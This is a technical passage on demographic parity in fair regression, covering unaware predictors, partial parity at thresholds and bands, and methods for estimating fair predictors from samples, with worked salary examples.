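Divol and Gaucher worked out the most accurate unaware predictor that satisfies parity between two groups. It depends on a person's features only through two numbers. One is $\eta(x)$, the best unconstrained prediction without the attribute. The other is a signed score of how far the features point to one group:

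$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\mathbb{P}(A\mid X=x)}{p_A}-\frac{\mathbb{P}(B\mid X=x)}{p_B},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of the population. The score is positive if the features are more common in A, negative if they are more common in B, and zero if they are equally common in both. For groups of equal size it runs from −2 to 2. North scores 1.2, East 0.4, South −1.2 and West −0.4.

An unaware predictor must give everyone from North the same prediction, so it cannot change the prediction for members of A without also changing it for members of B. Twenty members of A and twenty of B add equally to both groups' distributions whatever the prediction is, so only the surplus of 60 members of A affects parity. East has the same surplus of 60, but changing its prediction affects 300 people instead of 100. A given change in East's prediction therefore adds three times as much squared error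 as the same change in North's, without improving parity any more.

Divol and Gaucher express this as a transport cost, the cost of moving someone from $\eta(x)$ to a new prediction $y$:

$$\frac{(\eta(x)-y)^2}{|\Delta(x)|}.$$

The larger a person's score, the smaller the penalty for moving their prediction, so the penalty is smallest for people whose features reveal their group. People with a score of zero keep their original prediction. Parity then requires predictions for the surplus from the A-leaning colleges to have the same distribution as predictions for the surplus from the B-leaning ones.

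To achieve this, the solution pairs A-leaning features with B-leaning features and gives both the same prediction. If the two sides have original predictions $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ and scores $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the cheapest common prediction is

$$y=\frac{|\Delta_2|\,\eta_1+|\Delta_1|\,\eta_2}{|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|},$$

and the pair costs $(\eta_1-\eta_2)^2/(|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|)$ per unit of surplus. Pairing East with West would be expensive because neither can move cheaply. The best solution pairs North with West and East with South.

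| College | Original prediction | Score | Fair prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 | 1.2 | 57.5 | +7.5 |
| East | 50 | 0.4 | 52.5 | +2.5 |
| South | 60 | −1.2 | 52.5 | −7.5 |
| West | 60 | −0.4 | 57.5 | −2.5 |

Each fair prediction now goes to 200 members of A and 200 of B. The mean squared error rises by 18.75, whereas it would rise by 25 if everyone received a prediction of 55.

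Unlike the aware case, the general problem has no explicit formula, because it matches pairs of numbers to single predictions and ranks alone do not settle the matching. Divol and Gaucher prove that a unique best predictor exists if the pairs $(\eta,\Delta)$ are spread out enough in the population. (Four colleges are not, but the numbers here allow whole colleges to be paired.)

When the features determine the group, the solution reduces to the aware formula. The score is then $1/p_A$ for every member of A and $-1/p_B$ for every member of B. With these values, the common prediction becomes $p_A\eta_1+p_B\eta_2$, the weighted average from the aware formula. The cost of a pair becomes $p_Ap_B(\eta_1-\eta_2)^2$, and pairing people of equal rank minimizes the total cost.

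### Who gains and who loses

The unaware correction can reverse the order of people in the same group. A member of A from North earned 50 and now gets 57.5, while a member of A from South earned 60 and now gets 52.5. Although A had the lower average salary, the 20 members of A who went to South lose the most, because their college is typical of B. Divol and Gaucher warn that highly qualified members of protected groups could suffer this way.

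They also prove that some loss of order is unavoidable when $\eta$ fails parity and all features occur in both groups. Suppose a fair predictor kept the order within each group. One could then convert its predictions back into $\eta$, using the same conversion for both groups, because people with the same features have the same fair prediction and the same value of $\eta$. Since the fair predictions have the same distribution in both groups, $\eta$ would too, contradicting the assumption that it fails parity. The theorem counts new ties as a loss of order, so it also covers constant predictors.

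Exact parity can also add a lot of error when the features carry very little information about the sensitive attribute. Suppose the colleges are almost evenly mixed, with 51 members of A and 49 of B at North, 151 and 149 at East, 49 and 51 at South, and 149 and 151 at West. The original model predicts 50 for 50.5 percent of A and 49.5 percent of B. All the scores have shrunk by the same factor, so the best pairing and the fair predictions are the same as before, and parity still adds 18.75 to the mean squared error. An aware predictor could remove the same one-point gap by changing a few people's predictions, adding only 0.25. An auditor who tolerated a gap of one percentage point would accept the original predictions.

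Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect on simulated data in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*. They varied how strongly one of two features depended on the group. When the dependence was weak, their unaware method pulled predictions towards the overall mean and lost much of its accuracy. They attribute this to estimated scores close to zero, but the college example suggests that exact parity would hurt accuracy even if the scores were known perfectly.

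A further complication arises when the outcome is a yes or no and the user applies a cut-off to the predictions. For a cut-off $y$, the best fair unaware rule accepts people with

$$\eta(x)\ \ge\ y+\kappa\,\Delta(x),$$

where $\kappa$ is a number chosen to make the groups' acceptance rates equal. Because $\kappa$ changes with $y$, raising the cut-off can admit someone whom the rule rejected at a lower one. Divol and Gaucher show that if this never happens, applying any cut-off to the best fair predictor gives the best fair decision for that cut-off. If it does happen, there is at least one cut-off for which another fair rule makes less costly errors. Aware predictors do not have this problem.

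### Guessing the group and then correcting

A common shortcut is to estimate each person's group and apply the aware correction as if the estimate were true. Generali Lince and colleagues use an example to show why this fails. Predictions for group A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those for group B between 0.5 and 1. Everyone below 0.5 belongs to A, and two thirds of those above 0.5 belong to B, so the best guess assigns everyone above 0.5 to B.

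With the true groups, the aware correction would spread both groups evenly between 0.25 and 1. With the guessed groups, it treats the upper half of A as members of B and spreads them over the whole range. The lower half of A gets only the predictions assigned to A's lower ranks, between 0.25 and 0.625. As a result, 25 percent of A and 50 percent of B are above 0.625, where the aware correction would put half of each group.

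In another of their examples, a predictor satisfies parity between the guessed groups but not between the true ones. The lower half of the range of predictions contains 40 percent of one true group and 60 percent of the other.

They then tested the shortcut on three data sets, each with ten random splits into 80 percent training and 20 percent test data. The tasks were to predict people's ages from US census records, law students' first-year grades, and the rate of violent crime in US communities. They used linear regression for the original predictions and logistic regression to estimate the probability of each group. One version of the shortcut used the correction for the more likely group, and another averaged the two groups' corrections, weighted by each group's probability. For comparison, they ran an aware correction that used the true groups and their own unaware method. The unaware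 method estimates $\eta$ and $\Delta$ and solves the transport problem.

| KS distance left, as a share of the original | More likely group | Weighted average | Unaware transport | True group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age: men and women | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Grades: white and non-white students | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Crime: white-majority and other communities | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

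The shortcut removed between 44 and 73 percent of the KS distance on two of the three data sets, so the conclusion by Generali Lince and colleagues that it completely fails to enforce fairness fits only the census results. Even correcting with the true groups did not bring the distance to zero, because the methods learned their corrections from finite samples. In the simulations, the shortcut matched the aware correction only when the features nearly determined the group.

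Generali Lince and colleagues point out that a developer can still use an imperfect group label by adding it to the features and then estimating $\eta$ and $\Delta$ as usual. This gives the ordinary unaware predictor if the label is pure noise and the aware predictor if it is always right.

### Does parity cost less without the attribute?

Zhao claims that, when outcomes contain no noise, a predictor with access to the sensitive attribute loses more accuracy by satisfying parity than one without access. Whether this is true depends on the baseline used to measure each loss.

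An aware predictor can ignore the sensitive attribute, so the best fair aware predictor has a total error no higher than that of the best fair unaware one. The same holds without the parity constraint. Imposing parity increases the error of the best aware predictor more than that of the best unaware one only when knowing the group reduces error more without parity than with it.

One of Zhao's own examples is such a case. The features have the same distribution in two groups, which are taken here to be equally large, and outcomes are 1 higher than a common function of the features in one group and 1 lower in the other. An aware predictor can be perfect, whereas the best unaware predictor is always wrong by 1. That unaware predictor already satisfies parity, and it is also the best fair aware predictor. The example with four colleges gives the opposite result:

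| Mean squared error | Without parity | With parity | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao's example, aware | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zhao's example, unaware | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four colleges, aware | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Four colleges, unaware | 0 | 18.75 | 18.75 |

The colleges are a counterexample to the general claim, because a person's college determines their salary exactly and there is no noise. (The aware figure assumes that the employer can break ties among people from the same college.)

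Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the group, but a predictor can use the group to achieve this. The aware formula does so by using a person's rank within their group. This counts against Zhao's intuition that, under parity, predictors with and without access to the group are chosen from the same set.

The formal proof has a different gap. It uses the exact error of the best fair aware predictor, but for the best fair unaware predictor it uses only Zhao's lower bound, which is the smaller group's share times W2. The true error can exceed this bound. For the colleges, the bound and the aware predictor's root mean squared error are both 2.7, while the best fair unaware predictor's error is 4.3.

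Generali Lince and colleagues compared both kinds of predictor with the same baseline, the error of the uncorrected model. The aware correction multiplied that error by 1.01 on the census data, 1.03 on the law students and 1.64 on the communities. Their unaware method multiplied it by 1.06, 1.05 and 1.90. The unaware method had the higher total error on all three datasets, as the theory predicts, though the difference for the law students is no larger than the variation between splits.

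### Is inferring the group unequal treatment?

Disparate treatment is the legal term for treating people differently because of their group. An unaware predictor arguably avoids it, because two people with the same features always get the same prediction, whatever their groups, and nobody has to record or look up the group of the person concerned. An aware correction, by contrast, can give different salaries to two people from the same college because one belongs to A and the other to B.

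Divol and Gaucher nevertheless conclude that the best fair unaware predictor implements disparate treatment indirectly, because $\Delta$ is in effect an estimate of the missing attribute. In the college example, North and East have the same original prediction, and North's fair prediction is 5 thousand higher only because more of its students belong to A. The predictor can also respond to features unrelated to the outcome. If a hobby were common in A but unrelated to pay, having it could still change someone's predicted salary. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova found a pattern of this kind in simulations in 2018, and Divol and Gaucher's theorem explains it.

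Models without a fairness correction can also infer the group this way. In the skills-test example, the uncorrected model already adds 6 thousand multiplied by the probability that a person belongs to B. Anyone who counts inferring the group as unequal treatment also has to object to many ordinary models, including ones whose developers removed the attribute to be fair.

The disagreement is mainly about whether unequal treatment means using the attribute as an input or treating people differently because of their group, even when the group is only inferred. Under the first definition, the unaware predictor is acceptable, but so is a lender that uses postcodes as a stand-in for race. Under the second, replacing the attribute with an estimate doesn't remove the objection. The estimate also adds error and puts part of the burden on people who resemble the other group, such as the members of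 A who went to South. The second definition seems closer to what people object to in discrimination, so the main reasons to prefer an unaware correction are legal restrictions and missing data.

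## Partial parity

Exact parity can add a lot of squared error to close a gap that few people would notice, as in the example of the evenly mixed colleges. An employer who finds the added error too large can shrink the gap at every rank without closing it, or require equality in only one part of the pay scale. Unless stated otherwise, the predictors below receive the sensitive attribute as an input.

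### A smaller gap everywhere

Write $U(g)$ for the unfairness of a predictor $g$, the average squared W2 distance from its group distributions to their barycenter. For $f^*$ this equals the full price of parity, which is 50 in the salary example. Chzhen and Schreuder require a predictor to keep at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the original unfairness:

$$U(g)\le\alpha\,U(f^*).$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives exact parity, and $\alpha=1$ gives no constraint. They prove that the most accurate predictor meeting the requirement is a blend of $f^*$ and the best fair predictor $g^*$:

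$$g_\alpha=\sqrt{\alpha}\,f^*+(1-\sqrt{\alpha})\,g^*.$$

The blend moves each person's prediction a fraction $1-\sqrt\alpha$ of the way to their fair prediction. Its added error, the mean of $(f^*-g_\alpha)^2$, is therefore $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2$ times that of the fair prediction. At every rank, each group's distance from the common distribution is multiplied by $\sqrt\alpha$, so the squared distance is multiplied by $\alpha$ and the blend meets the constraint with equality.

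To see that nothing cheaper exists, take any predictor $g$ and let $\bar\nu_g$ be the barycenter of its group distributions. Then

$$\sqrt{U(f^*)}\;\le\;\Big(\sum_s p_s W_2^2(\nu_s,\bar\nu_g)\Big)^{1/2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}(f^*-g)^2}+\sqrt{U(g)} .$$

The left inequality holds because no distribution is closer to the groups' original distributions than their own barycenter. The right one is the triangle inequality, combined with the fact that changing a group's predictions costs at least the squared W2 distance between the old distribution and the new one. If $U(g)$ is at most $\alpha\,U(f^*)$, the root of the added error must be at least $(1-\sqrt\alpha)\sqrt{U(f^*)}$. Squaring gives

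$$\text{added error}\;\ge\;(1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2\,U(f^*),$$

which the blend attains. The argument works for any number of groups. It also shows that no predictor can beat a blend on accuracy without being less fair, or on fairness without being less accurate.

| Unfairness kept ($\alpha$) | W2 gap between the groups | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.1 | 0 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 4.3 |
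| 25% | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 23.4 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 40.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 50 |

Halving the unfairness adds 4.3 to the mean squared error, less than 9 percent of the 50 added by exact parity. Removing the last 1 percent adds 9.5, more than twice as much. The curve is steep near exact parity because unfairness depends on squared differences between the groups, which are tiny when the differences are small. If every prediction moves nine tenths of the way to its fair value, the differences between the groups fall to a tenth of their original size and the unfairness falls to a hundredth. The added error is then $0.9^2\times 50=40.5$, almost a fifth less than at exact parity.

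Part of that steepness arises because unfairness is measured as a squared distance, so halving it still leaves 71 percent of the W2 gap. At the 84th percentile of each group, the prediction is 57.9 thousand in A and 72.1 thousand in B, a difference of about 14 thousand, down from 20 thousand. The KS distance falls only from 0.50 to 0.36, and 20 percent of B have predictions above 70 thousand, compared with 0.2 percent of A. To halve the W2 gap, an employer has to set $\alpha$ to a quarter, which causes a quarter of the accuracy loss of full parity. Wei and colleagues found the same quadratic rule for gaps between averages.

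Chzhen and Schreuder prefer a relative target because "half of the original unfairness" is easier to interpret than an absolute limit on a KS distance. A relative target helps a developer compare versions of one model. It is less useful to a regulator, because a company that starts with a very unfair model can halve its unfairness and still treat the groups far less equally than a competitor that changed nothing.

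Like the predictions it combines, the blend keeps the order of people within each group and, with the group shares as weights, does not change the overall average. As with the blend for mean parity, changing $\alpha$ requires no retraining.

### Everyone part of the way, or some people all the way

A developer can also replace the limit with a penalty and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}(f^*-g)^2+\lambda\,D(g),$$

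where $D$ measures the distance between the two groups' predictions and a larger $\lambda$ makes it count for more. Generali Lince and colleagues solved this problem for two groups, with the squared W2 distance and with total variation. The choice between them decides who gets parity.

Take a member of A and a member of B whose predictions differ by $G$, and let $p$ be A's share of the population. Bringing the two together at their weighted average costs $p(1-p)G^2$. Under the Wasserstein penalty it pays to close part of every gap, and what remains is

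$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p)+\lambda}\,G .$$

The fraction is the same for every pair, so this is the same blend as Chzhen and Schreuder's, with $\sqrt\alpha$ equal to the fraction. For two groups of equal size, $\lambda=0.25$ leaves half of each gap.

Total variation counts how many predictions fail to coincide, however close they are, so moving two people closer together without making them equal adds error and earns nothing. The best predictor merges a pair completely if $p(1-p)G^2$ is at most $\lambda$ and otherwise leaves both people where they were. (The pairing itself can depart from equal ranks, because once a gap is too expensive to close its size no longer matters.)

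Suppose each group has three people, with predictions of 40, 50 and 60 in one and 42, 54 and 80 in the other. A Wasserstein penalty with $\lambda=0.25$ and a total variation penalty with $\lambda=25$ give these results:

| Rank | Before | Wasserstein | Total variation | Full parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40 and 42 | 40.5 and 41.5 | 41 and 41 | 41 and 41 |
| Middle | 50 and 54 | 51 and 53 | 52 and 52 | 52 and 52 |
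| Highest | 60 and 80 | 65 and 75 | 60 and 80 | 70 and 70 |
| Added error | 0 | 8.75 | 1.67 | 35 |

The total variation penalty gives four of the six people the same prediction as their counterparts, with less than 5 percent of the accuracy loss that full parity causes. It leaves the one large gap in place, so the W2 distance only falls from 11.8 to 11.5. The Wasserstein penalty halves the W2 distance, but nobody has the same prediction as their counterpart.

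Generali Lince and colleagues call the Wasserstein approach egalitarian, since everyone shares in the correction. They call the total variation approach sufficientarian, after the view that what matters morally is that people have enough. The second label fits loosely, because a total variation penalty gives equality to the people for whom it reduces accuracy little, and nothing ensures that those it leaves out have enough. In another company, the one large gap could be between the lowest-paid people in each group.

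Without the sensitive attribute, the penalties work in the same way on pairs of people whose features point to different groups. If their original predictions are $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ and their scores are $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the Wasserstein penalty leaves a gap of

$$\frac{\eta_1-\eta_2}{1+\lambda\,(|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|)} .$$

The gap closes further for people whose features reveal their group, because moving their predictions adds less error for the same gain in parity. The total variation penalty merges a pair if $(\eta_1-\eta_2)^2/(|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|)$ is at most $\lambda$. In the example with four colleges, $|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|$ is 1.6 for both pairs. A Wasserstein penalty with $\lambda=0.625$ therefore moves every college halfway to its fair prediction, so North goes from 50 to 53.75. A total variation penalty has no effect until $\lambda$ reaches 62.5, and then produces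 full parity.

They tested both penalties on the law student and US communities data, against two existing methods that also work without the attribute. FairReg chooses predictions from a fixed grid by stochastic optimisation, and FRAPPÉ trains a neural network to add a correction to the original prediction. The new method matched or beat both. FRAPPÉ lost accuracy as the penalty rose but never reached parity. The new method ran up to 28 times faster than FairReg, and a version that processes the data in small batches handled 200,000 records in seconds.

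Surprisingly, the Wasserstein penalty gave a better trade-off than the total variation penalty even when total variation was the measure of fairness. The final step of the method may explain this. To predict for new people, Generali Lince and colleagues fit a regression to the corrected predictions, and this tends to smooth out the abrupt jumps that total variation relies on.

### Parity above a threshold

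A hospital that monitors only its high-risk patients may not mind if predictions differ between groups among the healthy. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, use this example to argue for parity in the upper tail alone. They fix a threshold $c$ and a share $r$, and require for all groups $s$ and $s'$ that

$$F_s(t)=F_{s'}(t)\ \text{ for all } t\ge c,\qquad F_s(c)=r .$$

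Every cut-off from $c$ upwards then accepts the same share of each group, and exactly $1-r$ of each group lies above $c$. The best predictor again depends only on a person's rank $u$ within their group:

$$q_s(u)=\begin{cases}\min\{c,\;Q_s(u)\} & \text{if } u\le r,\\[2pt] \max\{c,\;\bar Q(u)\} & \text{if } u>r.\end{cases}$$

People at ranks up to $r$ keep their original predictions, capped at $c$. People at higher ranks get the weighted average from the full-parity formula, or $c$ if the average is lower. The predictions for this second group must be strictly greater than $c$, so Le Nhat and colleagues add 0.00001 for anyone raised to $c$.

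In the salary example, 37 percent of B, 0.1 percent of A and 18.5 percent of all employees have predictions above 65. If the employer wants parity above 65 and keeps the overall share at 18.5 percent, everyone in A with a prediction above 54.5 must move above 65, which leaves nobody in A between 54.5 and 65. In B, the 18 percent with predictions between 65 and 73.4 all drop to exactly 65. Another 2.7 percent of each group is placed just above 65, because the average of the two groups' predictions at those ranks is below 65.

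The same pattern appears in a simulation by Le Nhat and colleagues, with a threshold of 0 and a share of one half. Their histograms show a gap below the threshold in one group and a cluster just above it in the other. Applying their formula puts 38 percent of one group at the threshold and leaves the other group with no predictions between about −2.3 and 1.5.

These jumps separate people whose predictions were almost the same. Two members of A with predictions of 54.4 and 54.6 end up more than 10 thousand apart after the correction. Full parity would have moved them to about 63.8 and 64.2.

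Le Nhat and colleagues also describe a version in which the share above the threshold is free, and the method picks whichever share adds the least error. In the salary example this has an unwelcome effect:

| Share of each group above 65 | Added error |
|---|---|
| 18.5% (overall share unchanged) | 30.6 |
| 15.9% (the share under full parity) | 29.2 |
| 6.4% (the cheapest) | 26.2 |
| Nobody | 32.0 |

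Equalising access to salaries above 65 with the least loss of accuracy means cutting that access by about two thirds. Almost a third of B ends up at exactly 65, and average pay falls by about 1.1 thousand, whereas full parity weighted by group shares never lowers average pay. An employer who cares about access as well as equality should decide in advance what share of each group will earn more than 65.

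Requiring parity only above 65 loses more than half as much accuracy as full parity, although it constrains less than a fifth of each group. Local parity loses little accuracy only where the groups are already similar, and most of the loss arises at the top, where the salary distributions differ most.

Le Nhat and colleagues tested the method on data from 22,342 law students, 1,994 US communities and 20,640 Californian housing districts, the last divided into north and south. They predicted grades, violent crime and house values with random forests of 200 trees, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Lowering the threshold raised the mean squared error and reduced the KS distance over the whole range, so the method offers intermediate options between no correction and full parity. In each data set, the groups' cumulative distributions agreed closely above the threshold.

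### Parity over a band of ranks

Applicants with very high or very low scores seldom dispute the outcome, so an admissions office may care most about the people near the borderline. In *Enforcing Fairness Where It Matters*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) define parity over a band of ranks, such as the top 5 to 30 percent of each group. They require predictions within that band to have the same distribution in every group, so the quantile function $Q_s(u)$ must be the same across groups for each rank $u$ in the band and is unconstrained elsewhere. The work's later title, *Enforcing Fair Predicted Scores on Intervals of Percentiles by Difference-of-Convex Constraints* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), describes the method better, because the bands are defined by percentiles and the corresponding scores depend on the model.

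A band in the middle affects people outside it too. If the employer in the salary example gives both groups the average prediction at every rank in their middle half, this adds 14.3 to the mean squared error. The top of the band is then at 61.7, and most of A's top quarter earns less than that. Those people have to move up to 61.7 as well, or they would fall below colleagues they used to outrank and the band would contain different people. This raises the total to 18.7. (Adjusting the edges of the band would save a little.)

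He and colleagues build the constraint into training rather than correcting a finished model. This makes the optimisation hard, because the share of people above a cut-off jumps as the model's weights change. They replace each jump with a slope and check the constraint at ten ranks within the band. Each constraint can then be written as one convex function minus another. Their algorithm replaces the subtracted function with a straight-line approximation at the current weights, solves the resulting convex problem approximately, and repeats. They prove that the algorithm gets close to a point satisfying the usual conditions for an optimum, although a better solution may exist.

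Their experiments concern classification and turn a linear model's scores into yes-or-no predictions. The bands were the top 5 to 30 percent for census incomes, the top 25 percent for a bank's marketing calls and the bottom 30 percent for law students. At every level of fairness within the band, their method was more accurate than four alternatives on all three data sets. Most of the alternatives restrict how well scores rank people across the whole population, so they lost accuracy by reducing disparities outside the band, which the comparison did not count.

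He and colleagues also tested a weaker requirement involving a single cut-off. With it, the advantage held at every level of fairness only for the law students. On the other two data sets, the advantage appeared at high levels of fairness, and at lower levels the methods performed about equally.

They recommend that users with no particular band in mind choose one that contains the historical acceptance rate. If several bands contain it, they suggest the one where an unconstrained model is least fair. This keeps a developer from choosing a band where the groups' distributions of predictions already match.

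### Parity at chosen cut-offs, and pay reports

Charpentier and colleagues go further and require parity only at a few points. In one version the user chooses cut-offs $z_1,\dots,z_M$ and shares $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_M$, and every group must satisfy

$$F_s(z_m)=\ell_m\quad\text{for each } m .$$

In another version the shares must be equal across groups but the user does not specify them. For predictions restricted to a fine grid, both versions have a solution of the same form. With $p_s$ again the group's share of the population, a person with an original prediction of $f^*$ receives the grid value $y$ that minimises

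$$p_s\,(y-f^*)^2+\sum_m \lambda_{s,m}\,\mathbf{1}\{y\le z_m\}.$$

The last factor is 1 if $y$ is at or below the cut-off and 0 otherwise, so each $\lambda$ acts as a penalty on predictions at or below its cut-off, or as a reward if $\lambda$ is negative. Predictions close enough to a cut-off move above it to avoid a penalty or down to it to gain a reward, and the rest stay unchanged.

With a single cut-off at 65 in the salary example, the tolls are 50 for A and −50 for B. Predictions between 55 and 65 in A move to just above the cut-off, and predictions between 65 and 75 in B drop to it. Afterwards, 15.9 percent of each group has predictions above 65, and the mean squared error has risen by 7.8. Many predictions are now clustered at the cut-off, and A has none between 55 and 65.

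Charpentier and colleagues tested partial parity on simulated data, with 4,000 people in each of 30 runs and an average prediction about 32 higher in one group. Requiring parity only at the quartiles narrowed the differences there and distorted predictions less than matching the whole distributions did. Adding more cut-offs reduced the KS distance but increased the error. Forcing one group to match the other's quartiles could add a lot of error when the groups were far apart. Results on crime data from US communities were broadly similar.

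They argue that regulations often cover just a few points of the distribution. The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 and the United Kingdom's gender pay gap regulations of 2017 require employers to report medians and quartile statistics. These rules concern actual pay and require employers to publish the figures, not equalize them, but an employer who wants a good report has a reason to target exactly those figures.

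Suppose the employer in the example requires that 25, 50 and 75 percent of each group earn no more than 48.3, 55 and 61.7, the quartiles of the common distribution. This adds about 8.8 to the mean squared error, less than a fifth of what full parity adds. Each group then has a quarter of its members in each of the four pay bands. Yet 25 percent of B and almost nobody in A earn more than 70, almost the same as before.

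After this correction, A's median is also 50, even though exactly half of A is at or below 55, because nobody in A has a prediction between 50 and 55. Charpentier and colleagues treat fixing the share at a cut-off as equivalent to fixing a quantile, but that requires predictions arbitrarily close to the cut-off on both sides, and the best solution tends to leave a gap there. Setting a few people's predictions exactly at the cut-off corrects the median with almost no loss of accuracy.

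### When local parity is enough

None of these methods guarantees equal shares at every cut-off, as full parity does, and someone may later use the score at a different one. The table compares parity at a cut-off of 65 with a Chzhen and Schreuder blend that adds the same squared error, 7.8. For each cut-off, it shows the share of B above it minus the share of A, in percentage points.

| Cut-off | No correction | Blend | Parity at 65 only |
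|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 47 | 26 | 47 |
| 60 | 48 | 31 | 34 |
| 65 | 37 | 26 | 0 |
| 66 | 34 | 25 | 16 |
| 70 | 25 | 17 | 16 |

The reply is right that the local correction guarantees parity only at 65. Moving the cut-off to 66 brings back a gap of 16 points, because nearly all the members of A who qualified were just above 65. At 55 the correction doesn't reduce the gap at all. But the blend doesn't guarantee parity at any cut-off, and for the same error it leaves larger gaps at 65, 66 and 70. The local correction is more useful to an employer who is confident that the cut-off will be near 65, while the blend is more useful to one who has no idea where it will be.

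If the score is used only for one decision at one known cut-off, there is little reason to alter it. Accepting members of A above 55 and members of B above 75 on the original scale selects the same people as the corrected score does at 65, and the scores remain accurate. Separate cut-offs make the different treatment of the groups obvious, which may be a legal problem, but the corrected score treats them just as differently. Local parity is more useful when the number itself has consequences, as a salary or a premium does, but the pile-ups and jumps also do the most harm in those cases.

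Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen cut-offs can hide disparities elsewhere or serve as a superficial show of compliance. They recommend publishing the chosen points, testing how the results change with other choices, and checking the rest of the distribution. For a salary model, the most informative check is to compare the groups just above and just below each cut-off, where a local correction is most likely to have moved people only as far as required.

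## Learning a fair predictor from data, and what the benchmarks show

Computing the best fair predictor requires knowing $f^*$, its distribution in each group and each group's share of the population. In practice, an employer has to estimate all of these from a sample, so the resulting predictor is neither exactly fair nor as accurate as the optimal one.

### Correcting a trained model

Chzhen and colleagues estimate each part of the formula separately and then combine the estimates. Their method is a form of post-processing, which means that it changes the outputs of a trained model without retraining it:

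1. Train any regression model $\hat f$ on records with known outcomes.
2. Collect a further sample of people from each group. The method needs their features but not their outcomes.
3. Compute the model's prediction for each of them, and add a random number between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ to break ties. The authors suggest a tiny $\sigma$, such as 0.00001.
4. Split each group's predictions into two halves and sort both. One half is for finding ranks and the other for looking up values.
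5. For a new person, find the share of their group's rank half that lies at or below their own prediction. Look up the value at that rank in every group's value half, and average these values using the groups' shares as weights.

With hats for estimates and $\varepsilon$ for the random number, the fair prediction is

$$\hat g(x,s)=\sum_{s'}\hat p_{s'}\,\hat Q_{s'}\Big(\hat F_s\big(\hat f(x,s)+\varepsilon\big)\Big).$$

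In the salary example with equal groups, suppose the sample is very small and the rank half for A contains predictions of 43, 47, 52 and 58. The value halves contain 44, 49, 51 and 57 for A, and 41, 55, 66 and 78 for B. A new member of A with a prediction of 53 is above three of the four people in the rank half, so her estimated rank is 0.75. The third of four values is 51 in A and 66 in B, and her fair prediction is their average, 58.5. The exact formula would give her 61, so the small sample lowers her prediction by 2.5 thousand.

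The sorting is done once, and each new prediction then needs only a search through a sorted list. Most of the work also needs no outcomes, which is useful when outcomes arrive late. A lender, for example, knows every applicant's income immediately but may wait years to learn who repays, so it usually has far more records without outcomes than with them.

### Parity for any model, accuracy only for good ones

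The method's fairness guarantee holds for any population, however good or bad the model is. Suppose a group's rank half contains 500 predictions, which divide the number line into 501 gaps. A new member of the group is equally likely to land in any gap, because the sampled people come from the same population. The random numbers prevent ties, which would invalidate this argument. If both groups have samples of the same size, new members of A and B have the same chance of landing in each position, and the position alone determines the fair prediction. Parity therefore holds exactly, on average over all the samples the employer might have drawn. With samples of different sizes, the discrepancy at any threshold is at most $2/(N+2)$, where $N$ is the size of the smaller one.

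But the employer draws only one sample, and its gaps are uneven. Some contain more than their share of the population and others less. For the KS distance that results from a single sample, Chzhen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KS}]\;\le\;\frac{6}{\sqrt{N+1}} .$$

This bound is 0.19 when the smaller group has 1,000 people and 0.06 when it has 10,000. To guarantee a KS distance of 0.01, the employer would need about 360,000 people from the smaller group. The typical distance is much lower than the bound. Two random samples of sizes $n$ and $m$ from the same continuous distribution have an average KS distance of about $0.87\sqrt{1/n+1/m}$. With 1,000 people from each group, 500 of them in each rank half, this approximation gives about 0.055.

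Accuracy cannot come with so few conditions. If the base model returned random numbers, the corrected predictions would satisfy parity just as well and would be useless. Chzhen and colleagues therefore assume that large errors in $\hat f$ are very rare, and that typical errors shrink at a rate of $b_n^{-1/2}$ as the number $n$ of records with outcomes grows. They also assume that the density of $f^*$ within each group has both an upper and a lower limit. The average distance from the best fair predictor is then at most a constant times

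$$\max\Big\{\,b_n^{-1/2},\;\; \sum_s p_sN_s^{-1/2},\;\; \sqrt{K/N_{\text{all}}}\,\Big\},$$

where $N_s$ is the size of group $s$'s additional sample, $K$ is the number of groups and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number of people used to estimate the group shares. The three terms come from estimating $f^*$, the group distributions and the group shares.

The upper limit on density matters because the method relies on ranks. In the earlier example where A's predictions all lay between 49 and 51, the fair prediction jumped by about 20 at A's median. If the base model is wrong by 0.2 for someone near that median, the correction can turn that into an error of about 20. The lower limit prevents small errors in rank from producing large errors in value where few people have predictions nearby. Even normal distributions violate the lower limit, since their tails become arbitrarily thin. Chzhen and colleagues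 expect that a condition on the moments could replace it, but they consider the upper limit necessary.

### Building parity into training

Agarwal and colleagues impose parity during training. Their method first rounds each prediction, which lies between 0 and 1, down to a point on a grid (40 steps in their experiments). A rounded prediction amounts to a series of yes-or-no answers about whether it is at or above each grid point, so the regression problem becomes a set of linked classification problems.

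Each answer's score is the change it makes to the original loss. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.25, the outcome is 0.6 and the loss is the squared error from the middle of each step. Passing the grid point at 0.25 moves the prediction from 0.125 to 0.375 and changes the loss by −0.175. Passing 0.5 changes it by −0.05, and passing 0.75 by +0.075. The answers with the lowest loss are therefore yes, yes and no, which put the prediction in the step from 0.5 to 0.75. Adding up the changes at all the points a prediction passes gives its loss, apart from a constant.

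Parity adds a constraint for every group $s$ and grid point $z$:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{P}(g\ge z\mid S=s)-\mathbb{P}(g\ge z)\,\big|\le\varepsilon_s .$$

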